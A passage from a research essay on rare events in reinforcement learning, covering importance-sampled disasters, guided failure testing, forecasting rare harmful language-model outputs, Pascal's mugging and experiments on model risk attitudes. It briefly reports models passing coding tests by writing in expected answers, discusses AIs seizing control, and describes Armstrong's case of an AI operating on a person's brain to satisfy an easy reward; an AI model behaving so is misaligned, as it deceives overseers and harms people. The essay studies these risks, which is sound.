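The updates also become much smaller. With a step size of 0.01, a disaster sampled at even odds lowers an estimate of 1.1 by about 0.2, compared with about 100,000 at the natural rate, and in the long run the estimate stays within a point or two of −8.9. But if the software clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 before applying the weights, the disaster contributes only a millionth of a point to the average, as it did without importance sampling.

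Leaving out the weights would make the agent far too cautious. If the penalty for the disaster were only 10,000, the dangerous action would be worth 1.09 and the agent should take it. But an agent trained at even odds without the weights would value it at about −5,000.

Unlike the ordinary update rules, this one includes the event's probability, ε, which the designers must supply, so the agent learns from their estimate. More training cannot correct a wrong estimate, because the designers also choose how often the simulator produces the event. In the disaster example the estimate can be somewhat off, since the agent avoids the dangerous action as long as ε is at least a hundredth of the true rate. But as with the jackpot, measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10 per cent takes about a hundred million tries. Network operators may have enough records of broken links to do this, but no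 such records exist for a new kind of accident.

### From judging a policy to learning one

Frank and colleagues first tested their method on randomly generated processes with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the process entered with probability 0.001 at each step. The rare event was a gain rather than a disaster, with a reward of about 10,000 compared with about 1 for ordinary transitions. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 real steps for every step of their own method, enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one rare event. Their method was still more accurate over 70 runs. It did nearly as well as an older algorithm that needs to know and control every transition probability.

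The second test simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years (a daily probability of 1/1,460) and stayed down for about 12 hours. The network had nine links and no spare connections, so a single failure cut it in two and brought large penalties for undelivered traffic. Frank and colleagues put the daily chance of at least one failure at about 0.009, although nine independent links would give about 0.006. Their method raised this chance to 0.155, so each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary method's fluctuated widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

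In both tests the policy was fixed, so the agent learned how large the fragile network's losses were but not how to build a better network. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Q-learning, which does change the policy. In its simulation, a mobile user moves between areas, and a network operator decides which nearby server should run the user's application and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per time step. Keeping a backup incurs a small ongoing penalty, whereas a failure without one incurs a penalty of 15,000 in the version with nine servers.

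In one state of that version, the agent valued running the application without a backup at about −75 and with a backup on a different server at about −15. A backup on the same server was worth −81, because one failure would disable both copies. Siew and colleagues report lower average costs overall than with Q-learning at the natural failure rate, but higher costs while nothing was failing. An ordinary learner would probably also have learned to use backups eventually, since failures at the natural rate are ten thousand times as common as the event in the disaster example.

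### Rare situations

In these experiments, the agent cannot see the event coming. Other dangers arise in situations an agent can recognise, such as a child standing near the road. Designers can show the agent more of these situations without using weights, because meeting more children in training doesn't change the best way to drive past one. Weights matter only if the agent confuses these situations with ordinary ones, or if its network is too small to handle both well.

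In *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* (2022), Chan, Lampinen and colleagues built three environments to measure how agents perform in rare situations. "Zipfian" refers to Zipf's law, by which a few words in a language are very common and most are rare. In one environment, the agent enters a room with three objects, drawn from a set of 50, and must lift the one named in an instruction. On the first draw, the most common object has an 83 per cent chance of being chosen and the rarest has a chance of about 7 in a million.

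An agent trained in this environment was almost perfect when objects appeared as often as in training, but with the ten rarest objects it acted correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. This weakness barely affected its average score because those objects rarely came up. Chan and colleagues therefore report two further scores, one for the rarest fifth of situations and one that weights all situations equally. Changes to the learning objective, changes to the agent's memory and additional training on the structure of its observations brought moderate improvements. But the agents still did much worse in rare situations than agents that had met every situation equally often. This supports deliberately oversampling rare situations, at least when designers know which situations matter.

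### Learning from weaker agents

Designers often have no such list, and random testing is a slow way to make one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test its car for at least that distance to be confident that the car is worth using.

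Their alternative uses earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They train a network on data collected during the agent's training to predict from the starting conditions whether a version will fail. To find a failure of the final agent, they draw many starts and run the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate how often the agent fails, they favour risky starts in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, then correct for this with importance weights. The square root keeps more low-risk starts in the sample, which is useful because chance also affects the result of each run.

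Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, where failure meant falling.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
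| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The numbers in the first two rows are medians over five agents. Guided testing typically needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 passed random testing without falling, so random testing could not distinguish between them. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable.

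This method was used to test finished agents, but developers could add the failures it finds to the training data. It reduces the amount of testing needed only if the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. Errors in the predictor do not bias the estimated failure rate as long as every start has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor rates a dangerous start as very low risk, most tests will miss that danger and the estimate will usually be too low.

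### An adversary in the other car

Some accidents depend on what happens after an episode begins. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that controls part of the environment at every step. In one test, a car turned left across an intersection at constant speed while the adversary drove another car. With normal driving, the two crashed in 1.7 of every million episodes. The adversary learned to accelerate early and caused a crash in about 75 per cent of episodes. Xu, Huang and colleagues then used importance weights to estimate the normal crash rate from these results.

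Xu and colleagues report that the estimate converged within about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need about 1.76 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one crash. But the estimates from their five runs averaged about 2.8 per million with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a single run could be far off. A competing method also produced many crashes but estimated the normal crash rate at almost zero, probably because it explored only some of the ways to crash.

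*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily a learned sampler can miss one of the ways a system fails. The paper estimates how often a controller lets a balanced pendulum fall, which happened about twice in 100,000 episodes. After 50,000 episodes, the typical error of random sampling was about as large as the failure rate. In one version of the task, a single learned sampler found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. Its estimates were about half the true rate and hardly varied between runs, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the mistake. Using two samplers, each able to specialise in one direction, reduced the error to about 10 per cent. The paper's methods failed when the sampler had to control many variables at once, as it would in heavy traffic.

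Xu and colleagues leave the training of safer drivers to future work and suggest training them against such an adversary. The importance weights would then be essential, because a driver trained on a 75 per cent crash rate without them might learn never to turn left.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers can calculate how likely a language model is to write a given text, so they can measure how close it is to a failure that has not yet happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to predict failures at a larger scale than they had tested. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

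Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) ∝ n^(−k)

where k is a positive constant. They estimate k from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend the curve. Suppose Q is one in 100 million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The number of zeros has halved, and the law predicts that it will halve again with every tenfold increase in n. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then succeed about 1 per cent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10 per cent.

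Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and their forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 per cent of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

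The experiments covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, and they assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones. People trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries, so real failures could be more common than forecast. The method also does not change the model, although developers could train the model to refuse the riskiest queries. Like other ways of extrapolating from smaller signals, the method would not help with the disaster example.

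### Disasters nobody has thought of

A designer cannot simulate a disaster that nobody has imagined. This is especially a problem for importance sampling because it requires both a description of the event and its probability.

One reply is that designers only need to define the bad result, and a search can then discover its causes. Xu and colleagues specified that cars should not collide, and their adversary found ways to cause collisions. But a search can only find causes that the simulator contains, so it can't discover that a car skids on ice if the simulator has no ice.

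Another approach is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Uesato and colleagues' predictor for the humanoid does this to some extent by predicting a higher risk for starts unlike those in its memory. An agent could likewise slow down or call a person when it does not recognise its surroundings. This precaution causes many false alarms, and it does not help with disasters in familiar surroundings, as in the disaster example.

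I find a third reply more convincing, which is that one precaution often covers many causes.

Designers who simulate only some causes of a disaster may also protect the agent against others, because the same precaution can work against several causes. For example, a backup on a second server protects the user whether the first server fails because of a heat wave, a software fault or an attack. This doesn't help with a disaster whose consequences are new, because the agent has had no reason to learn a precaution against it.

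### Imagined jackpots

The same technique could teach an agent to accept Pascalian offers. Suppose a designer adds Bostrom's mugger to the simulator. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day, and Pascal puts the odds that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. If the simulated mugger keeps his promise half the time, each payoff gets a weight of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and so counts as 200 days. Handing over the wallet then returns an average of 100 days, minus the one day the wallet is worth, so the agent learns to hand it over within a few tries.

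Frank and colleagues' proportional rule would make the mugger keep his promise in about 99 per cent of simulated offers, because nearly all of the offer's value comes from the payoff. A larger payoff imagined by the designer at the same odds would raise that share further. Simulating imagined threats in the same way would teach the agent to pay blackmailers.

Designers could avoid this by including only events with a recorded frequency, but they would then leave out every disaster that has not happened yet. A better test is whether they can calculate an event's probability from things they have measured. If two independent safety systems each fail once in a thousand uses, both will fail about once in a million uses, even if nobody has seen it happen. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the mugger's claimed powers from outside the Matrix. This gives designers a reason to simulate the steamroller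 and leave out the mugger, although many real dangers fall in between.

### Leaving one disaster out

To test how far simulated disasters protect an agent, researchers could build a simulator with twenty kinds of accident, each with a known probability. Some agents would train with all twenty oversampled and correctly weighted, some with nineteen treated this way and the twentieth left out, and some with every accident at its natural rate. The researchers would then measure the losses from the omitted accident, using importance sampling again so that the test did not take millions of runs. They would repeat this with a different accident left out each time.

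If the agents trained on nineteen kinds avoided most losses from the twentieth, designers would not need to foresee every disaster. If they did no better than agents trained at natural rates, simulation would protect only against the kinds of disaster included in training. The researchers should also present all the agents with false threats and promises to check whether training on rare disasters had made them easier to exploit.

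Developers cannot learn from a simulator alone which real dangers it lacks. To find out, they would have to publish a predicted rate for each kind of failure before releasing a system, then compare those rates with the failures recorded in use. If most recorded failures were of kinds already in the simulator, the main task would be to get their probabilities right. If most were of kinds it lacked, better sampling within the simulator would do little to prevent them.

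## From sampled rewards to offers described in words

An agent can learn from the rewards it gets from a simulated mugger who sometimes keeps his promise. A real mugger only describes a reward, so the agent's response depends on the habits it formed in training. It may ignore the offer, or it may multiply the stated probability by the stated reward and act on the result.

### Whether trained agents want reward

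The best-known argument for expecting indifference is in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that reward changes an agent during training, but the agent need not end up wanting it. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the habits that led the robot to put the trash away. The robot may later learn that pressing the button itself would produce reward, but none of its habits developed from thoughts about reward, so it has no particular motive to press it.

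Turner also considered a huge reward that the agent has never received. Value iteration, a planning method that passes value back from each state to the states before it, would eventually send an agent across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. This is guaranteed only if the agent takes every state into account. Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, and concluded that such theorems don't apply to real agents.

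On this view, a mugger who promises the robot 10¹⁸ units of reward is offering something it doesn't want. But he could promise to put away 10¹⁸ pieces of trash instead. If the robot plans ahead, wants as much trash put away as possible and thinks his story has any chance of being true, it has a motive to pay. Turner's argument therefore protects an agent only against offers of reward itself, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offered happy days.

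One objection to Turner is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. He answered that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in the room, training selects equally for agents that seek red objects. Some readers object that Turner's title combines two questions, since the learning algorithm can push towards higher reward while the policy it produces pursues something else. Others point to agents that plan by maximising an explicit reward function. Turner accepts AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, as an exception, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods without a model of the environment.

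Language models are a harder case. Some pass programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Critics regard this as pursuing reward, while Turner regards it as an unintended way of doing the task, and the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell who is right. The 2022 essay left open what happens when training starts from a model that has already read about reward. Partly because language models start this way, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

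The mugger can avoid this dispute by promising whatever the agent does pursue. A bigger problem for the resistance view is that reward can strengthen a method of deciding. Language models earn reward for solving mathematics problems, some of which require multiplying a probability by a payoff. A model that learns to do this with ordinary odds can apply it to numbers that never appeared in its training.

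### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

The mugger's arithmetic works on an agent that maximises expected utility. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris has summarised, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects a common argument that advanced AI will be such an agent. The argument is that a trader could otherwise lead the AI into a certain loss, as with a Nicolausian discounter. But companies survive in competitive markets although their boards often vote by majority, which can produce inconsistent preferences even if every member is consistent. An AI also gains nothing by guarding against trades that nobody will offer it.

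Bales adds that an agent could avoid every certain loss and still not maximise expected utility, because it might violate a condition called continuity. Suppose an agent prefers the jackpot to the sure reward, and the sure reward to nothing. If it values them at 10,000,000, 1 and 0, it gambles when the chance of winning is above one in ten million and otherwise keeps the sure reward. Continuity requires the agent to refuse the gamble if the chance of winning is small enough. An agent that violates continuity here would give up the sure reward for any chance of the jackpot, even one in 10 quadrillion.

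Such an agent never accepts a certain loss, because it always has some chance of winning. Bales calls such agents quasi-exploitable and sees no strong reason to expect AI systems not to be. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could therefore be easier to mug than one that does.

He also argues that nobody could predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility, since its choices depend on what it values. Its training might provide clues, but then most of the prediction comes from assumptions about the training.

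### Errors in favour of the unfamiliar

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value can also pay the mugger by mistake, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose an agent knows that a sure reward is worth 1 and has ten unfamiliar offers that are really worth 0. Its estimates for the offers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each offer has a 16 per cent chance of looking better than the sure reward, but there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten does. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54.

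Q-learning passes this error to earlier states, because its target for one state includes the highest action value estimated for the next state. Without discounting, a state that leads to this choice would appear worth about 1.59 on average instead of 1. An agent that keeps learning corrects the error after a few worthless tries.

In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed record of earlier behaviour and cannot try the offers it overrates, so the error remains. Researchers call this extrapolation error. One remedy lowers the estimates of actions missing from the record. Another uses one network to choose the action and a second to value it, to address the bias from choosing the maximum.

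The size of these errors depends on the size of the promise only if the network uses the promised amount as an input. Suppose an agent trained with traders who promised between 1 and 10 and paid nine times out of ten. A network that learned to multiply the promise by 0.9 would value a promise of 10¹⁸ at 9 × 10¹⁷, while a network whose output levels off above the largest promise it has seen would value it at about 9. Both fit the training data equally well, so we can't tell from those data which one the agent has learned.

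### Planning with a described payoff

An agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment multiplies probabilities by payoffs again, so its choice depends on where the model gets them. A model based only on the average of 100,000 losing gambles predicts a payoff of 0, and an agent that plans with it still refuses the jackpot gamble. But if the agent has read that a jackpot exists, it may reserve some probability for it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for doing this, estimates the chance of an event as

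(times it happened + 1) / (tries + 2)

After 100,000 losses, the agent estimates the chance of winning at about one in 100,000. With a prize of 10,000,000, the gamble's estimated value is 100, so the agent gambles even though its sample average is 0. It would stop only after about ten million losses.

A mugger can exploit this persistence, as he can with an optimistic agent. The designer sets a ceiling on the payoff the optimistic agent expects, but this agent takes the size of the payoff from the mugger's description. If he promised 10¹⁸ and asked for 1 each time, he could take money from the agent about 10¹⁸ times.

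### An AI that is unsure what people want

Uncertainty about goals can lead to a similar result without a mugger. Some researchers want an AI to learn what to value by observing what people do. Stuart Armstrong describes a danger of this approach in *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*. The AI explains a person's behaviour using a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. Different pairs of reward and planner can explain the same behaviour.

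Armstrong imagines an AI that can perform brain surgery to make a person follow any policy it chooses. If the AI leaves the person alone, it can serve the person's ordinary wants, with an expected value of V. If it operates, it can choose a new policy that fits whichever allowed reward the AI can then satisfy best, and the value of that reward is Ω.

The sensible explanation of the patient's new behaviour is that the surgery overrode what the patient wanted. But the behaviour also fits the hypothesis that the patient wanted the new reward all along in the event of surgery. A careful Bayesian does not give this hypothesis a probability of zero, so let it be ε. If W is the value that the surgery leaves for the patient's ordinary wants, the AI compares

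surgery: εΩ + (1 − ε)W

no surgery: V

Setting W to zero gives Armstrong's simplified condition for operating:

εΩ > V

With V at 100 and ε at one in a million, the AI operates if Ω is more than 100 million. If Ω is a billion, surgery is worth 1,000 and leaving the patient alone is worth 100. Watching the patient for longer doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

One reader objected that a person's policies are limited, so they couldn't see where the value becomes large enough to count as a mugging. The reply was that the AI compares how well it can satisfy a complicated human goal in practice with the theoretical maximum for a goal chosen because it is easy to satisfy. A modified person could satisfy "the human doesn't eat" far more completely than an ordinary person could satisfy ordinary wants.

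Armstrong suggested dividing each reward by the highest value the AI could achieve for it. In the example, V and Ω would both become 1, and the surgery would be worth a millionth. He was not sure one correction at the start would always work, and repeated corrections would make the AI's plans inconsistent over time.

His case applies to systems that keep several hypotheses about what humans want and act on the average of those hypotheses. Developers of language models more commonly train a single reward model, so his case has little direct bearing on language models.

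### How language models respond to stated odds

Experiments suggest that newer language models often calculate expected values when offered a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They repeated each offer 50 times to find the sure amount that a model treated as equivalent to the gamble. This amount was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Earlier models were closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning, which makes an expected value easier to calculate.

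*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 99.9 per cent of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and 0.2 per cent of trials where the gamble had the lower one. For GPT-4o mini, an older model, the figures were 83 and 54 per cent.

But a model that only calculated expected value would not become more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models do, using coin flips that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. The table shows roughly how much expected value each model would give up for a sure payment.

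| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. In a related test, the researchers told models that their tokens would determine a further benefit, such as extra computer processors or money for a person. The models' choices changed reliably in 20 of 42 comparisons, and 18 of those changes were towards the sure amount.

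This much caution would not protect a model from a mugger. Even a model that valued every gamble at 1 per cent of its expected value would accept if he multiplied his promise by slightly more than a hundred. The model could resist him only if its caution grew as fast as his promises, and the experiments cannot show whether it does.

Some of this caution may come from training unrelated to gambles. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion across 50 models. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics scores reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

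Models may also learn attitudes to risk from human writing. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models show patterns described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles, and attributed this to heuristics carried by language. In this theory, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when the probabilities are stated. People who learn the odds from experience often give them too little weight, as Teodorescu and Erev's students did. If models have picked up the habits of people who read about gambles, they might overvalue a jackpot when it is described to them, even if they would have ignored it after learning about it by sampling.

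### The St. Petersburg game as a test

The closest published evidence on tiny stated probabilities comes from the St. Petersburg game. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. At the higher of two settings for the randomness of the answers, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. By this measure, most models resembled people, who also offer little.

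The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. Removing the largest prizes should not make the game more attractive, but 26 of the 28 models now bid in line with the exact expected value. The two least likely outcomes each have a probability of just under one in a million, and each adds $1 to the expected value. A player who ignored chances below one in a million would therefore bid $19, the same as in the unlimited game.

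A bid of $21 therefore gives one-in-a-million chances their full weight, which is what the mugger needs. Models may have bid low in the original game because they had read about a famous paradox, or because it is hard to name a price for something of infinite value. Neither reason would protect a model much against an offer with a finite prize, whose expected value is easy to calculate. However, the models only had to state a price and had nothing to lose, so they may have treated the question as an exercise.

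### Training models to refuse long shots

Developers could instead train models to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes this as a safeguard against AIs with the wrong goals. Such an AI might prefer a likely small payment for cooperating to an uncertain chance of seizing everything. As an example, they use exponential utility with λ = 0.01, in the form

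u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility never exceeds 1, so a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5. A 51 per cent chance of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or just over 0.5, so the AI prefers the $394. This utility would also protect the AI against a mugger's promises, but not against his threats.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then described prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of the cases with these larger prizes. This rose to about 70 per cent with fine-tuning on worked answers, 52 per cent with training on pairs of better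 and worse answers, and 39 per cent with adjustments to the model's internal activations.

This is good evidence that a habit learned from descriptions can extend to payoffs far outside the training data. The worked answers showed the model how to choose, so it didn't need to sample a win or a loss. But even after the most effective training, it still took the risky option in about a third of the astronomical cases, so a mugger could repeat his offer until the model accepts.

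In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught four models a written description of a risk-averse character, using open-ended situations instead of numerical choices. In one test item, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles, either of which could lose all of it. The first has an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000, and the second has a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. Their expected gains are $14,280 and $678,800, but the first has the higher expected utility under the target utility function because its chance of ruin is 14 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

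The researchers also tested the models in other formats, some of which required the model to act through a software tool, read words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, or divide a budget freely. Across four kinds of changed test, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target action about 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well as character training or better. When there was no menu, models trained on menus often put their whole budget into the gamble, so a model's choices from a menu can be a poor predictor of how it allocates money.

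The training also made some models too cautious. The larger Gemma model refused every favourable gamble close to the point of indifference. The wording of the character description could cause a different problem in the disaster example. One trait in it is not giving up a plainly good bet to remove a tiny chance of loss. A model that interpreted this loosely might take the dangerous action, even though the utility formula in the same description rules it out.

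### What a direct test would need

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a language model must give up something that matters to its task for a chance as small as the mugger's. Pascal's mugging also appears not to have been tested as an offer that a model meets while doing other work. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and acknowledge that tiny chances of extreme payoffs need study. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it behaves as an agent. Asking a model about the puzzle would not show whether it would accept such an offer, because a model that has read the arguments can explain why one should refuse and still accept when the offer arrives in an email.

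A direct test could give an agent 1,000 credits for a long purchasing task and score it on the credits left at the end. Occasionally, the agent would get a message offering a stated chance of winning a prize, and it could pay 5 credits to enter with a tool call. The chance would range from one in two to one in 10 quadrillion, with larger prizes for smaller chances so that the expected payoff stayed at 50 credits. The wording should not resemble the published puzzles. In one version, the software would run a real lottery at the stated odds. In another, a stranger would promise the prize, and the agent would have to judge whether to believe the promise.

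Before the test, researchers would train three groups of copies with reinforcement learning. The first group would get offers that paid out as often as stated, with chances of at least one in 20. The second would get the same offers but never win a prize, and the third would get no offers. The training should leave out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, because that division could teach the first group to refuse good offers with a one-in-20 chance.

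If responses depend on experience with sampled payoffs, the first group should accept the test offers and the second should refuse them, whatever the numbers. If they depend on calculation, all three groups should accept the lottery at every probability, but refuse it once the prize is cut enough to bring the expected payoff below 5 credits. A model that ignores tiny probabilities would refuse whenever the probability fell below some threshold, even if the prize were larger. With 400 runs of each version, a difference of ten percentage points between two acceptance rates would be clear.

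The researchers would also describe each offer to the same copies in a separate conversation and ask what an agent should do. Comparing these answers with the payments would show how well a model's stated view predicts its behavior. A final version would replace the prize with a true warning that a profitable purchase has a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous loss, to test whether agents that refuse the mugger also ignore real dangers.
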